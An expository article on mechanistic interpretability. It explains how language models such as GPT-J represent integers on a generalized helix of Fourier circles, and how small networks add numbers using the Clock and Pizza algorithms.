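# Helical number representations and counting manifolds in language models

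## Background: how a language model holds a quantity

Mechanistic interpretability studies the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, and what those numbers represent. One of its topics is how language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, hold quantities. For example, a model needs some internal trace of the 37 to complete "37 + 25 =" with 62, and some trace of how full the current line is to break lines of text at 60 characters. Since 2024, researchers have found several models that represent such a quantity as a position on a circle or a more complicated curve, rather than only as an amount along a line. Most of the evidence comes from two cases. GPT-J and similar open models represent integers on a generalized helix, which combines several circles with a line. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of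 text on a curve in about six dimensions.

### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or numbers, and it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-J has a single token for each integer from 0 to 361, and Llama-3.1-8B has one for each integer from 0 to 999. These models receive 37 as one symbol, with no more visible connection to 38 than "cat" has to "dog". During training, the models learned whatever order or digit structure they have for numbers.

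These models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, at each token position, and researchers call this vector the residual stream. It starts as a fixed vector for the token, and every layer then adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a result, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream is a vector with hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for different layers to use different parts of the space. You could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and get the same behaviour,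 so there is no reason to expect the value 37 to be stored in one particular entry.

Attention heads move information between token positions, and each head has two separable parts. The query-key part determines where the information comes from. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can draw on, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and converts these scores into weights that add up to one. The output-value part determines what information moves. A matrix transforms the vector at each source position, and the head adds the weighted sum of the results to the current position. In "37 + 25 =", the two numbers are at different positions and the answer has to appear after the equals sign, so some heads must bring the numbers together. A query-key score can also compare two quantities, because the dot product of two vectors of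 a given length is large when they point the same way.

The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes one dot product with the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function (commonly one that replaces negative values with zero), and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each possible next token. These scores determine the tokens' probabilities.

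### Why 37 does not fit on one direction

*Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) recounts why most researchers gave up the simplest guess about where a network stores concepts, which is one neuron per concept. Some neurons track a recognisable concept, but many others have no clear meaning, and since the 1980s Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart have argued that a network spreads each concept over many neurons. The natural unit is then a direction, a single line through the vector space, which one dot product can read. A well-known example is word-vector arithmetic, where King minus Man plus Woman lands near Queen.

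*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the linear representation hypothesis in two parts: the dot product of a model's activation vector with a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of that direction shifts the model's behaviour to match. There is good evidence for the hypothesis in particular cases. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a chat model refuse a request or comply with it. A related idea, superposition, holds that a model can store far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which causes some interference between concepts.

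Refusal can be present to a greater or lesser degree, so a direction suits it, but integers are harder to represent this way. Suppose a model stored integers as lengths along one direction, with 37 at 37 units. This would take only one dimension, and a dot product with a threshold could separate the numbers below 50 from the rest. But the dot product would only rise or only fall as the integers increased, so no single threshold could separate 37 from both 36 and 38, or separate the even numbers from the odd ones.

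A model could instead give every value its own perpendicular direction, which would make 37 easy to pick out. But the integers from 0 to 99 would then need a hundred dimensions, and 37 would be exactly as far from 38 as from 90, so a small error would be no better than a large one. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) argues that one dimension is not expressive enough for a count and that one dimension per value is wasteful. It reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the count along a curve that bends through a few dimensions.

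The months of the year make a small example of such a code. Number them from 1 to 12 and choose two perpendicular directions, u and v, each of length one. Give month m the vector

cos(30m°) · u + sin(30m°) · v

All the combinations of u and v form a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace (a subspace is the flat space that a set of directions spans). The months lie on a circle in this plane. The circle is a feature manifold, a smooth curve or surface whose points correspond to the values of one variable. One number, the angle, locates a month on the circle, but the circle itself needs two dimensions. Neither u nor v alone distinguishes all the months. For example, February (60°) and October (300°) both have the value 0.5 along u. With u and v together, each month has its own point, December is next to January, and "three months later" is always a quarter turn.

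Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found this arrangement in real models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months lie in calendar order around circles. Whether this refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means, as Chris Olah pointed out in response in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The word had covered both the claim that every feature is one-dimensional and the claim that features add together and grow stronger by scaling. A circle contradicts the first claim but can still satisfy the second, which Olah considers more important. Below, "feature" means any unit into which researchers decompose a model's activations (the intermediate vectors it computes), whether or not that unit is a single direction.

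Researchers see seven points for seven days and draw the circle through them. Olah suggested that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence of a continuous representation. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that combined a clock time and a day. The time of day moved the vector around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as a phrase such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When they moved the vector along the circle at an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to sit in a circle. Continuity is less of a concern for whole numbers, since nothing in the task falls between 37 and 38, but a smooth curve through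 a set of points is still an interpretation that needs its own test.

### Remainders as positions on circles

Months repeat every year, so a circle is a natural way to represent them. Although integers never repeat, their remainders after division by a fixed number do. For example, 7, 17, 37 and 97 all leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 10. If the integers wind around a circle that completes one turn every ten steps, all the numbers ending in 7 land on the same point, seven tenths of the way round.

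The period, T, is the number of steps in a full turn. An integer a on a circle of period T has the coordinates cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), which together form a Fourier feature. The positions for 37 are as follows.

| Period T | Remainder of 37 | Angle | What the circle shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 180° | whether the number is even or odd |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | the remainder after division by 5 |
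| 10 | 7 | 252° | the last digit |
| 100 | 37 | 133.2° | the last two digits |

With period 2, even numbers sit at 0° on the circle and odd numbers at 180°. The sine is always zero, so one direction is enough.

A circle of period 10 gives no information about the tens digit, and a line that gives rough size may be too imprecise to distinguish neighbouring numbers, but together they can identify a number. If the line places it between 33 and 41 and the circle gives a last digit of 7, the number is 37. A line plus four Fourier features takes at most nine dimensions, whereas a separate direction for each of a hundred values would take a hundred. To find which periods are present, researchers take a model's vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on in order and apply a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the sequence repeats at each period.

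### Finding a representation and testing whether the model uses it

Researchers usually start with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If a few directions account for nearly all the variation among a hundred number vectors, researchers can plot the vectors along those directions and look for a shape. Olah warns against dismissing the leftover variation as noise, because a model may need those small components to keep the right distances between values.

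A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's stored activations. The method's main weakness is that the probe is trained separately from the model, which stays unchanged. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, the probe's score therefore measures what someone can extract from the activations, but doesn't show whether the model uses it. A flexible probe may also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang check for this by training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does. But a probe that passes the check can still be reading a property that the model doesn't use. Belinkov describes experiments in which models were trained on data where a property never varied, which made it useless for their task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from those models. Engels and colleagues cite an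 example with numbers, in which Hanna and colleagues found a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 that turned out to play no causal part.

A good probe score does not establish the shape of a representation either. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear regression that recovered the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, yet the counts lay on a curve. A linear probe can work well on a curve, just as height alone tells you how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase.

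Showing that a model uses a representation requires an intervention. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another. For example, they might save the vector at the token 37 while the model processes "37 + 25 =", insert it at the token 52 while the model processes "52 + 25 =", and measure how much the logit for 62 rises. A large rise means the vector carried information that later layers use. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix more strictly by inserting a vector computed from a fitted formula instead of the real one. If the computed vector works nearly as well, the formula has captured what the model uses, so this test is much better evidence for a shape than a plot is.

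In the opposite test, ablation, researchers remove a component or a subspace, often by setting it to zero or to its average value, and see what the model can no longer do. If performance drops, that does not prove the subspace was devoted to the quantity in question, because it may hold other information too. If performance doesn't change, another part of the model may hold a copy of what was removed, as Barez and colleagues note.

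Unlike most of the methods so far, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to choose a quantity in advance. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once. Each direction in the dictionary is called a dictionary feature, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it. A crosscoder is a variant that covers several layers. Both the sum and the dictionary assume that the pieces of an activation are directions, and the method tends to split a circle into many of them. Finding many dictionary features for a quantity therefore does not prove that the model represents it as many separate things.

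### The question, and the models behind the evidence

A quantity that occupies several dimensions can be described in more than one way. Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count as ten dictionary features, a six-dimensional subspace, a curve inside that subspace, and 150 probes, one for each count. They regard these as complementary views of the same object and use whichever suits the experiment. That is reasonable, but the descriptions are not interchangeable. Researchers can use the subspace to identify what to remove, but it doesn't specify the order of the values within it. The curve does, so researchers can also use it to predict what should happen when they move the activation a short way along it. Dictionary features require no prior guess about the quantity, but they break one variable into many pieces, and researchers then have to work out how the pieces fit together.

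The models in these experiments are mostly small, or date from 2021 to 2024. GPT-J, released in 2021, gets about a fifth of two-digit additions wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on it rather than the far more accurate Llama-3.1-8B because GPT-J's MLP layers are simpler to analyze. Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku are both from 2024. The newest models may represent numbers differently.

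## How GPT-J represents the integers from 0 to 99

In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark described GPT-J's representation of numbers as a generalized helix. Their description combines elements of three simpler ones that other researchers had already proposed for language models: a line, a circle for each digit, and a sum of waves.

### A line, digit circles and waves

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) argued that models represent numbers along a line. They gave LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number. The predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer, and a small neural network used as a probe did no better. But at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the right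 number.

Zhu and colleagues also pushed Mistral-7B's activations along the direction that their probe had found for the answer. The model then gave a larger answer 73% of the time at the best layers. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction, but the test was lenient because any larger number counted as a success. Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the model representing each number as a position on a single line. Mistral-7B receives each digit as a separate token, and when they replaced the vector at one digit, only that digit's contribution to the sum changed. For example, in 5678 + 1234, replacing the vector at the 7 with one for a 9 changed the answer from 6912 to 6932, as if the first number had been 5698.

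Levy and Geva (2025) propose in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent each digit of a number separately. They started from the mistakes that Llama 3 8B makes when it adds seven numbers. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, whereas most would be near misses if the model stored sums along a line with some noise. Levy and Geva then trained a separate probe for each digit, which placed the digit on a circle of ten points. On numbers outside the training set, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. When they repeated this with other bases, accuracy was around 70% in base 5 and below 20% in the rest. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle of 2,000 points almost never gave the right value.

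They also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles. In a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Pushing the activation along a line toward a chosen number worked less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore have some causal role, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also represents the number in some other form, or had already passed it on before the layer they edited.

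The third account came from Fourier analysis. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They converted the output of each late attention and MLP layer into scores for every possible answer and measured which periods were strong in those scores. The short periods that stood out were about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, for example, one MLP layer raised the score of every even number, because 108 is even. Waves with long periods raised the scores of numbers near 108, and waves with short periods distinguished 108 from the numbers around it.

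To check that GPT-2-XL needed both long and short waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out. Removing the long waves from the MLP outputs reduced accuracy to 36%, and the wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from the attention outputs reduced accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. Removing long waves from the attention outputs or short waves from the MLP outputs lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. GPT-2-XL had been fine-tuned on sums, so these results alone did not show what an ordinary language model does. But Zhou and colleagues also looked briefly at GPT-J without fine-tuning and found similar sparse peaks in its layer outputs, and 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10.

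These accounts are similar. Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit is a Fourier feature of period 10. Their circle for the tens digit is nearly a feature of period 100, except that the position on it stays fixed for ten numbers and then jumps by 36°, while the position on a period-100 circle advances 3.6° with every number. The remaining steps were to combine the circles and the line in one formula and to test whether a model could use that formula's values in place of its own activations.

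### The formula, worked through for 37

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on 360 consecutive integers starting at 0 and took the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform showed clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, along with several strong long periods. When they applied PCA to the numbers from 0 to 99, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the number. They therefore proposed that the vector for an integer a is

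helix(a) = C · B(a)

where B(a) is a list of nine values:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The list depends only on the integer. C is a matrix with nine columns, each a vector of 4,096 entries, the width of GPT-J's residual stream. Multiplying the two scales each column by its value in the list and adds the results. The formula would trace an ordinary corkscrew if it had only the linear term and one circle, but with four circles sharing that linear term it traces the generalized helix.

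The table gives the code for 37 and, for comparison, for 38 and 47. Each cell in the circle rows lists the angle, then its cosine and sine.

| Part of the code | 37 | 38 | 47 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear term | 37 | 38 | 47 |
| T = 2 | 180° (−1, 0) | 0° (1, 0) | 180° (−1, 0) |
| T = 5 | 144° (−0.81, 0.59) | 216° (−0.81, −0.59) | 144° (−0.81, 0.59) |
| T = 10 | 252° (−0.31, −0.95) | 288° (0.31, −0.95) | 252° (−0.31, −0.95) |
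| T = 100 | 133.2° (−0.68, 0.73) | 136.8° (−0.73, 0.68) | 169.2° (−0.98, 0.19) |

The numbers 37 and 38 are almost in the same place on the T = 100 circle, but they are 36° apart on the T = 10 circle, 72° apart on the T = 5 circle and on opposite sides of the T = 2 circle. The numbers 37 and 47 coincide on the T = 10, T = 5 and T = 2 circles and differ only in their positions on the T = 100 circle and the line.

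The T = 2 sine is zero for every integer, so only eight of the nine functions are usable, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's fitted column for that sine is negligible. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) dropped the sine for the same reason when they trained Llama-3.1-8B toward ideal circles.

Period 2 has a clear peak when the Fourier transform covers 360 numbers but not when it covers 361, which Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge as a limitation of their analysis. Part of the cause is probably arithmetic. A Fourier transform over N numbers only measures waves that complete a whole number of cycles in N steps. The alternation of even and odd completes 180 cycles in 360 steps but 180.5 in 361, so with 361 numbers it falls halfway between two measurable waves and its strength spreads over many of them. A wave of period 10 completes 36.1 cycles in 361 steps,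 which is much closer to a whole number, so its strength spreads less. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept period 2 because it helped in their later causal tests and because many of the neurons involved in addition respond with that period.

The choice of period 100 is partly an assumption. The Fourier transform had several strong long periods, which "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" interprets cautiously. The paper uses 100 because it was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. The period-100 circle makes exactly one turn over the integers from 0 to 99, so nothing in the data repeats with that period. In the fit, this circle represents a number's approximate size, much as the line does.

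### Fitting the helix and patching it in

Kantamneni and Tegmark used linear regression to find the matrix C in the formula, separately at each layer. GPT-J processes text from left to right, so in "37 + 25 =" the vector at 37 can't depend on the 25. Each layer therefore has just one vector for each value of a, a hundred in all. They first used PCA to reduce these vectors to 100 dimensions, which discards essentially nothing, since a hundred vectors can't span more than that. They then found the C that best predicts the reduced vectors from B(a), and reversed the PCA step to turn the result back into full-sized vectors.

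The researchers tested whether GPT-J could add with the formula's output. They patched fitted vectors such as helix(37) into prompts with a different first number, and measured how much this raised the logit for the fitted number plus the prompt's second number. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts, using only sums GPT-J answers correctly.

The table compares the helix with four alternatives by how much each raises the correct answer's logit, at the layer where the rise is largest. The real vector for 37 gives an idea of how much effect a perfect description would have. The PCA baseline is the real vector cut down to its first nine principal components. The circle fit is the helix formula without the linear term. The polynomial fit uses the powers of a from a to a⁹, so it has nine functions, as the helix does, but none of them is periodic. The same comparison was also run on five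 other tasks.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circle | PCA | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

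On addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real vector, and PCA recovers 74%. The first nine principal components keep more of the variation among the vectors than any other nine dimensions could, so the helix must keep less. It still does more to restore the right answer, so the variation it keeps must be the part GPT-J uses for adding. The polynomial recovers only 37%, so a smooth curve with the same number of terms does not work as well as the helix's circles.

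Nine functions might fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several controls. When they shuffled the numbers, so that the formula for 37 had to match the vector for some other integer, the fit had no causal effect. When they fitted C on 80% of the numbers and patched in only the remaining 20%, the helix and the circle still beat PCA, so the formula predicts usable vectors for integers that the regression never saw. The formula also worked for the second number in the sum, and in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B it beat the baselines for most choices of how many circles to include.

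Removing only the helix dimensions from the vector at the token *a* damaged GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the whole vector. Patching had shown that the helix is nearly enough for addition, and this ablation shows that the model also needs those dimensions.

The continuity test is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with only the T = 100 circle to all the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 into the same space. Each landed roughly where it should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. They take this as evidence of a true feature manifold rather than unrelated points that happen to look like one. The result shows that the arrangement is regular enough to predict where a missing integer belongs. But 93 should fall between 92 and 94, so the large circle alone seems to be accurate only to within a few units. The test also doesn't check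 positions between integers, and the weekday circle failed at such in-between positions when Gupta and colleagues tested it.

The helix was not fully present in GPT-J's input. Patching worked much better with fits to the first layer's output than with fits to the raw token embeddings, the fixed vectors the model starts with, so some of the processing that makes numbers usable for addition happens in the first layer.

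### What the linear term adds

The circle fit scores 6.83 on addition and the helix fit scores 7.21. The line, which makes the shape a helix, adds only 0.38, or about 5% of the real vector's effect. As expected, it adds nothing when the task is to tell even numbers from odd ones.

Subhash Kantamneni explained in a blog post about the paper that he and Tegmark included a line because it's hard to see how a model could decide which of two numbers is greater with Fourier features alone. The distances between GPT-J's number vectors are also direct evidence for a line. On a circle of period 100, 0 and 99 are neighbours, only 3.6° apart. If GPT-J used only circles, the distance between two number vectors would grow as the numbers moved apart and then shrink as they approached opposite ends of the range. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the distance keeps growing, though more and more slowly. Something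 in the representation therefore separates 0 from 99, and the linear term is the simplest candidate.

Addition apparently makes little use of the linear term, perhaps partly because the T = 100 circle already carries most of the same information. From 0 to 99, the sine of period 100 rises for a quarter of the range, falls for half and rises again, while the linear term only rises. The correlation between the two is −0.78. A regression has trouble separating the contributions of two terms this strongly correlated, which may be why their fitted columns are noticeably similar in direction while most of the others are close to perpendicular. The small gap between the circle and the helix therefore measures what the linear term adds once the circle is there, not how much GPT-J relies on rough size.

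A line alone would be a poor basis for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to GPT-J's number vectors, using the first 50 principal components, and the fit looked nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.997. They then added pairs of numbers using their points on the line, counting a sum as correct if the result was closest to the point for the right answer. For sums below 100, this worked less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring integers are so close together on the line that even a small error gives the wrong integer. They are far apart on the circles with shorter periods, so the same amount of noise is less likely to change the answer. Levy and Geva had made a similar argument for digits, noting that a 1% error turns 120 into 121 on a line but is too small to change any single digit when each is represented separately.

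It is also doubtful whether the line stays straight over a wider range. Zhu and colleagues fitted the logarithm of their numbers, though mainly because the numbers had up to ten digits and fitting them directly made the regression unstable. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that a number's logarithm explains 55 to 63% of the variation in distances between number representations, while its digit count explains 8 to 15%. Between 0 and 99, a straight line may be a good enough approximation to a scale that compresses larger numbers.

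### Where the helix falls short

PCA outperforms the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the simple equation. GPT-J gets at least 80% of each of these tasks right, so some of the information it needs must lie outside the helix. On integer division, even the polynomial does as well as the helix. That makes some sense, since dividing by 5 and rounding down gives the same answer for every integer from 35 to 39, so the task mostly requires a smooth measure of size.

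The result for the equation x − 37 = 0 is more surprising. The model only has to repeat the 37, yet the helix recovers just 68% of the real vector's effect, and PCA does little better, at 71%. Copying a token may depend on features that identify that particular token, and nine dimensions may be too few to encode them for a hundred tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the helix for addition and may use additional structure for other tasks, and the table doesn't support a stronger claim.

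The fit covers only 0 to 99 because, in a PCA of all 360 integers, the first component jumps sharply at 100. GPT-J therefore seems to keep three-digit numbers in a different part of the space. But the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 came from all 360 integers, most of which have three digits, so the circles with these periods presumably continue beyond 100 even though the linear component breaks there.

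Later work on other models supports this. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the token embeddings for 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Each model has only one embedding for each integer, so a probe tested on 42 can't have seen 42 in training. They therefore gave the probe a fixed table of sines and cosines with one row for each integer. The probe learns to match embeddings with rows, so it can use the table to recognise integers it has never seen. It recovered the exact number almost every time in most of the models. Linear and logarithmic probes were less accurate, as was the same design with a table of binary digits, and accuracy fell to zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings.

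Zhu and colleagues' predictions were therefore rough largely because their linear probe could not recover the exact values contained in the embeddings. Kadlčík and colleagues also found that the sine pattern matters for arithmetic, at least on a small scale. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, their probe misread only four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999). When they adjusted those four embeddings until the probe read them correctly, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

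*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same authors, extended this to the inner layers and to numbers in ordinary text, such as quantities in recipes and medical notes. Probes based on sine waves read the number correctly more than 80% of the time in nearly all cases, and a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. But probes trained only on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text. This is a reason for caution about GPT-J, because every prompt in the helix experiments was a short arithmetic problem. In eight models, the same 63 frequencies were the strongest in the number embeddings. That is far more than the four periods in the helix, although the 63 frequencies cover a range of numbers ten times as wide. The four periods may be a good summary of a larger set.

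OLMo 2 32B is the one clear exception to the pattern. Its embeddings show little sign of waves, and the sine probe did badly on them, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than most of the models whose embeddings do show the pattern. A model can therefore add accurately without visible waves in its embeddings. OLMo 2 32B may build the circles in a later layer, as GPT-J partly does, or it may add in some other way.

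## Adding by rotation: from small networks to GPT-J

To complete "37 + 45 =", GPT-J has to combine two helices at different token positions and produce 82. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that it adds the numbers' angles on each circle, much as a clock hand at 10 moves forward three hours to 1. They took the idea from much smaller networks trained only to add.

### Small networks that arrange numbers in a circle

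These small networks do modular addition, which means they add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 53. Each number started as a random 256-entry vector, which gave no information about which numbers were neighbours. The network soon memorised its training examples but got other pairs wrong, and a PCA of its number vectors showed no structure. Much later it began to get unseen pairs right, and when it could answer all of them, the number vectors formed a circle. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

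Liu and colleagues explain why an orderly arrangement of number vectors helps a network add pairs it hasn't seen. Suppose a network combines two numbers by adding their vectors, and the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same total as those for 6 and 8. If the network has learned 6 + 8 = 14, it will also give 14 for 5 + 9, because its remaining layers receive the same input. The totals match when the vectors are evenly spaced points on a line. When the points are on a circle, the totals point in the same direction from the centre but can differ in length, so the network gives the same answer if it ignores length.

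In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its number vectors contained six noticeable frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. Each of these five corresponds to a circle. On one circle, a step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a turn, or about 45°, and on the others it covers 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113. The periods are therefore not whole numbers, and each of the 113 numbers has its own position on every circle.

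### The Clock algorithm

Let θ be the angle of one step on a circle of period T, so θ = 2π/T. The number a sits at the point (cos θa, sin θa). Adding b means rotating this point by a further angle θb, and the rule for rotating a point gives the angle-sum identities:

cos θ(a + b) = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb

sin θ(a + b) = sin θa · cos θb + cos θa · sin θb

The right-hand sides contain only coordinates the network already has for a and b. A sum that goes past the end of the range needs no separate step, since 390° is the same position as 30°.

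The network must then turn the new point into a score for every possible answer c. Its final matrix contains cos θc and sin θc for each c, and the dot product of these with the new point is

cos θ(a + b) · cos θc + sin θ(a + b) · sin θc = cos θ(a + b − c)

This equals 1 when c has the same position on the circle as a + b, and it is smaller everywhere else. The network adds up the scores from all its circles, each with some weight A:

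logit(c) = Σ A · cos(2π(a + b − c)/T), summed over the periods T

The cosines all equal 1 at the right answer, but at a wrong answer they have different values and partly cancel. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) derives the same formula for a transformer that learned modular multiplication.

In Nanda and colleagues' network, a single circle would only narrowly identify the right answer. On the 14/113 circle, eight steps make almost exactly one turn, so an answer that is 8 too high lands just 3° from the right one and scores 0.998. But on the 35/113 circle, the two answers are 172° apart, and the wrong one scores −0.99.

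The identities require products such as cos θa · cos θb. Attention can compute some of these, since it multiplies the vector from one position by a weight that may depend on another number. An MLP can approximate them too, because a nonlinear function of x + y usually contains something like a term in xy, as (x + y)² contains 2xy. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads approximately computed such products, and that 433 of the 512 MLP neurons closely followed a formula built from products of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

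The rest of the algorithm also fits the weights closely. The final matrix reads the MLP along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. Cos θ(a + b) or sin θ(a + b) explained 93 to 98% of the variance along these directions, and a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When the researchers removed any of the five frequencies from the logits, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose substantially. When they removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%, so the remainder was mostly noise. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar result for other models that learned modular arithmetic, where five frequencies in the MLP were sufficient and necessary.

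The circuit formed well before the network's accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Nanda and colleagues date the jump to a later stage, when training removed the memorised answers that had been competing with the circuit. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives a more extreme example from networks without attention. Wrong labels in the training data had left some of these networks with an accuracy of 0.40%, yet their weights largely followed the rule that the output angle is the sum of the input angles. Idealised networks built from the same angles reached 95.8% accuracy.

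### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the Clock algorithm and found that a similar network can add in another way. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the Clock. In the other, they fixed all attention weights at the same value, so attention could only average the two number vectors.

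The average of two points on a circle is their midpoint, which lies inside the circle:

½(cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb) = cos(θ(a − b)/2) · (cos(θ(a + b)/2), sin(θ(a + b)/2))

The midpoint's direction depends on the sum a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference a − b. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. Their midpoint is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling the angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The midpoint of 11 and 2 is also at 15°, but farther from the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the other side of the centre, at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, or 30° again. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for the different answers divide the circle into slices like those of a pizza.

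The network still has to double the angle, but it can do this without multiplying its inputs. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t, and two neurons that replace negative values with zero can together compute an absolute value. The score from one circle is then approximately

|cos(θ(a − b)/2)| · cos θ(a + b − c)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the Pizza's weakness, because it shrinks to zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the two sums differ. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the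 network with ordinary attention got them all right.

The constant-attention network also had three weaker circles that turned twice as fast as the main ones. Numbers on opposite sides of a main circle nearly coincide on the matching faster circle, so their midpoint lies near its rim. With all six circles, the network made no errors.

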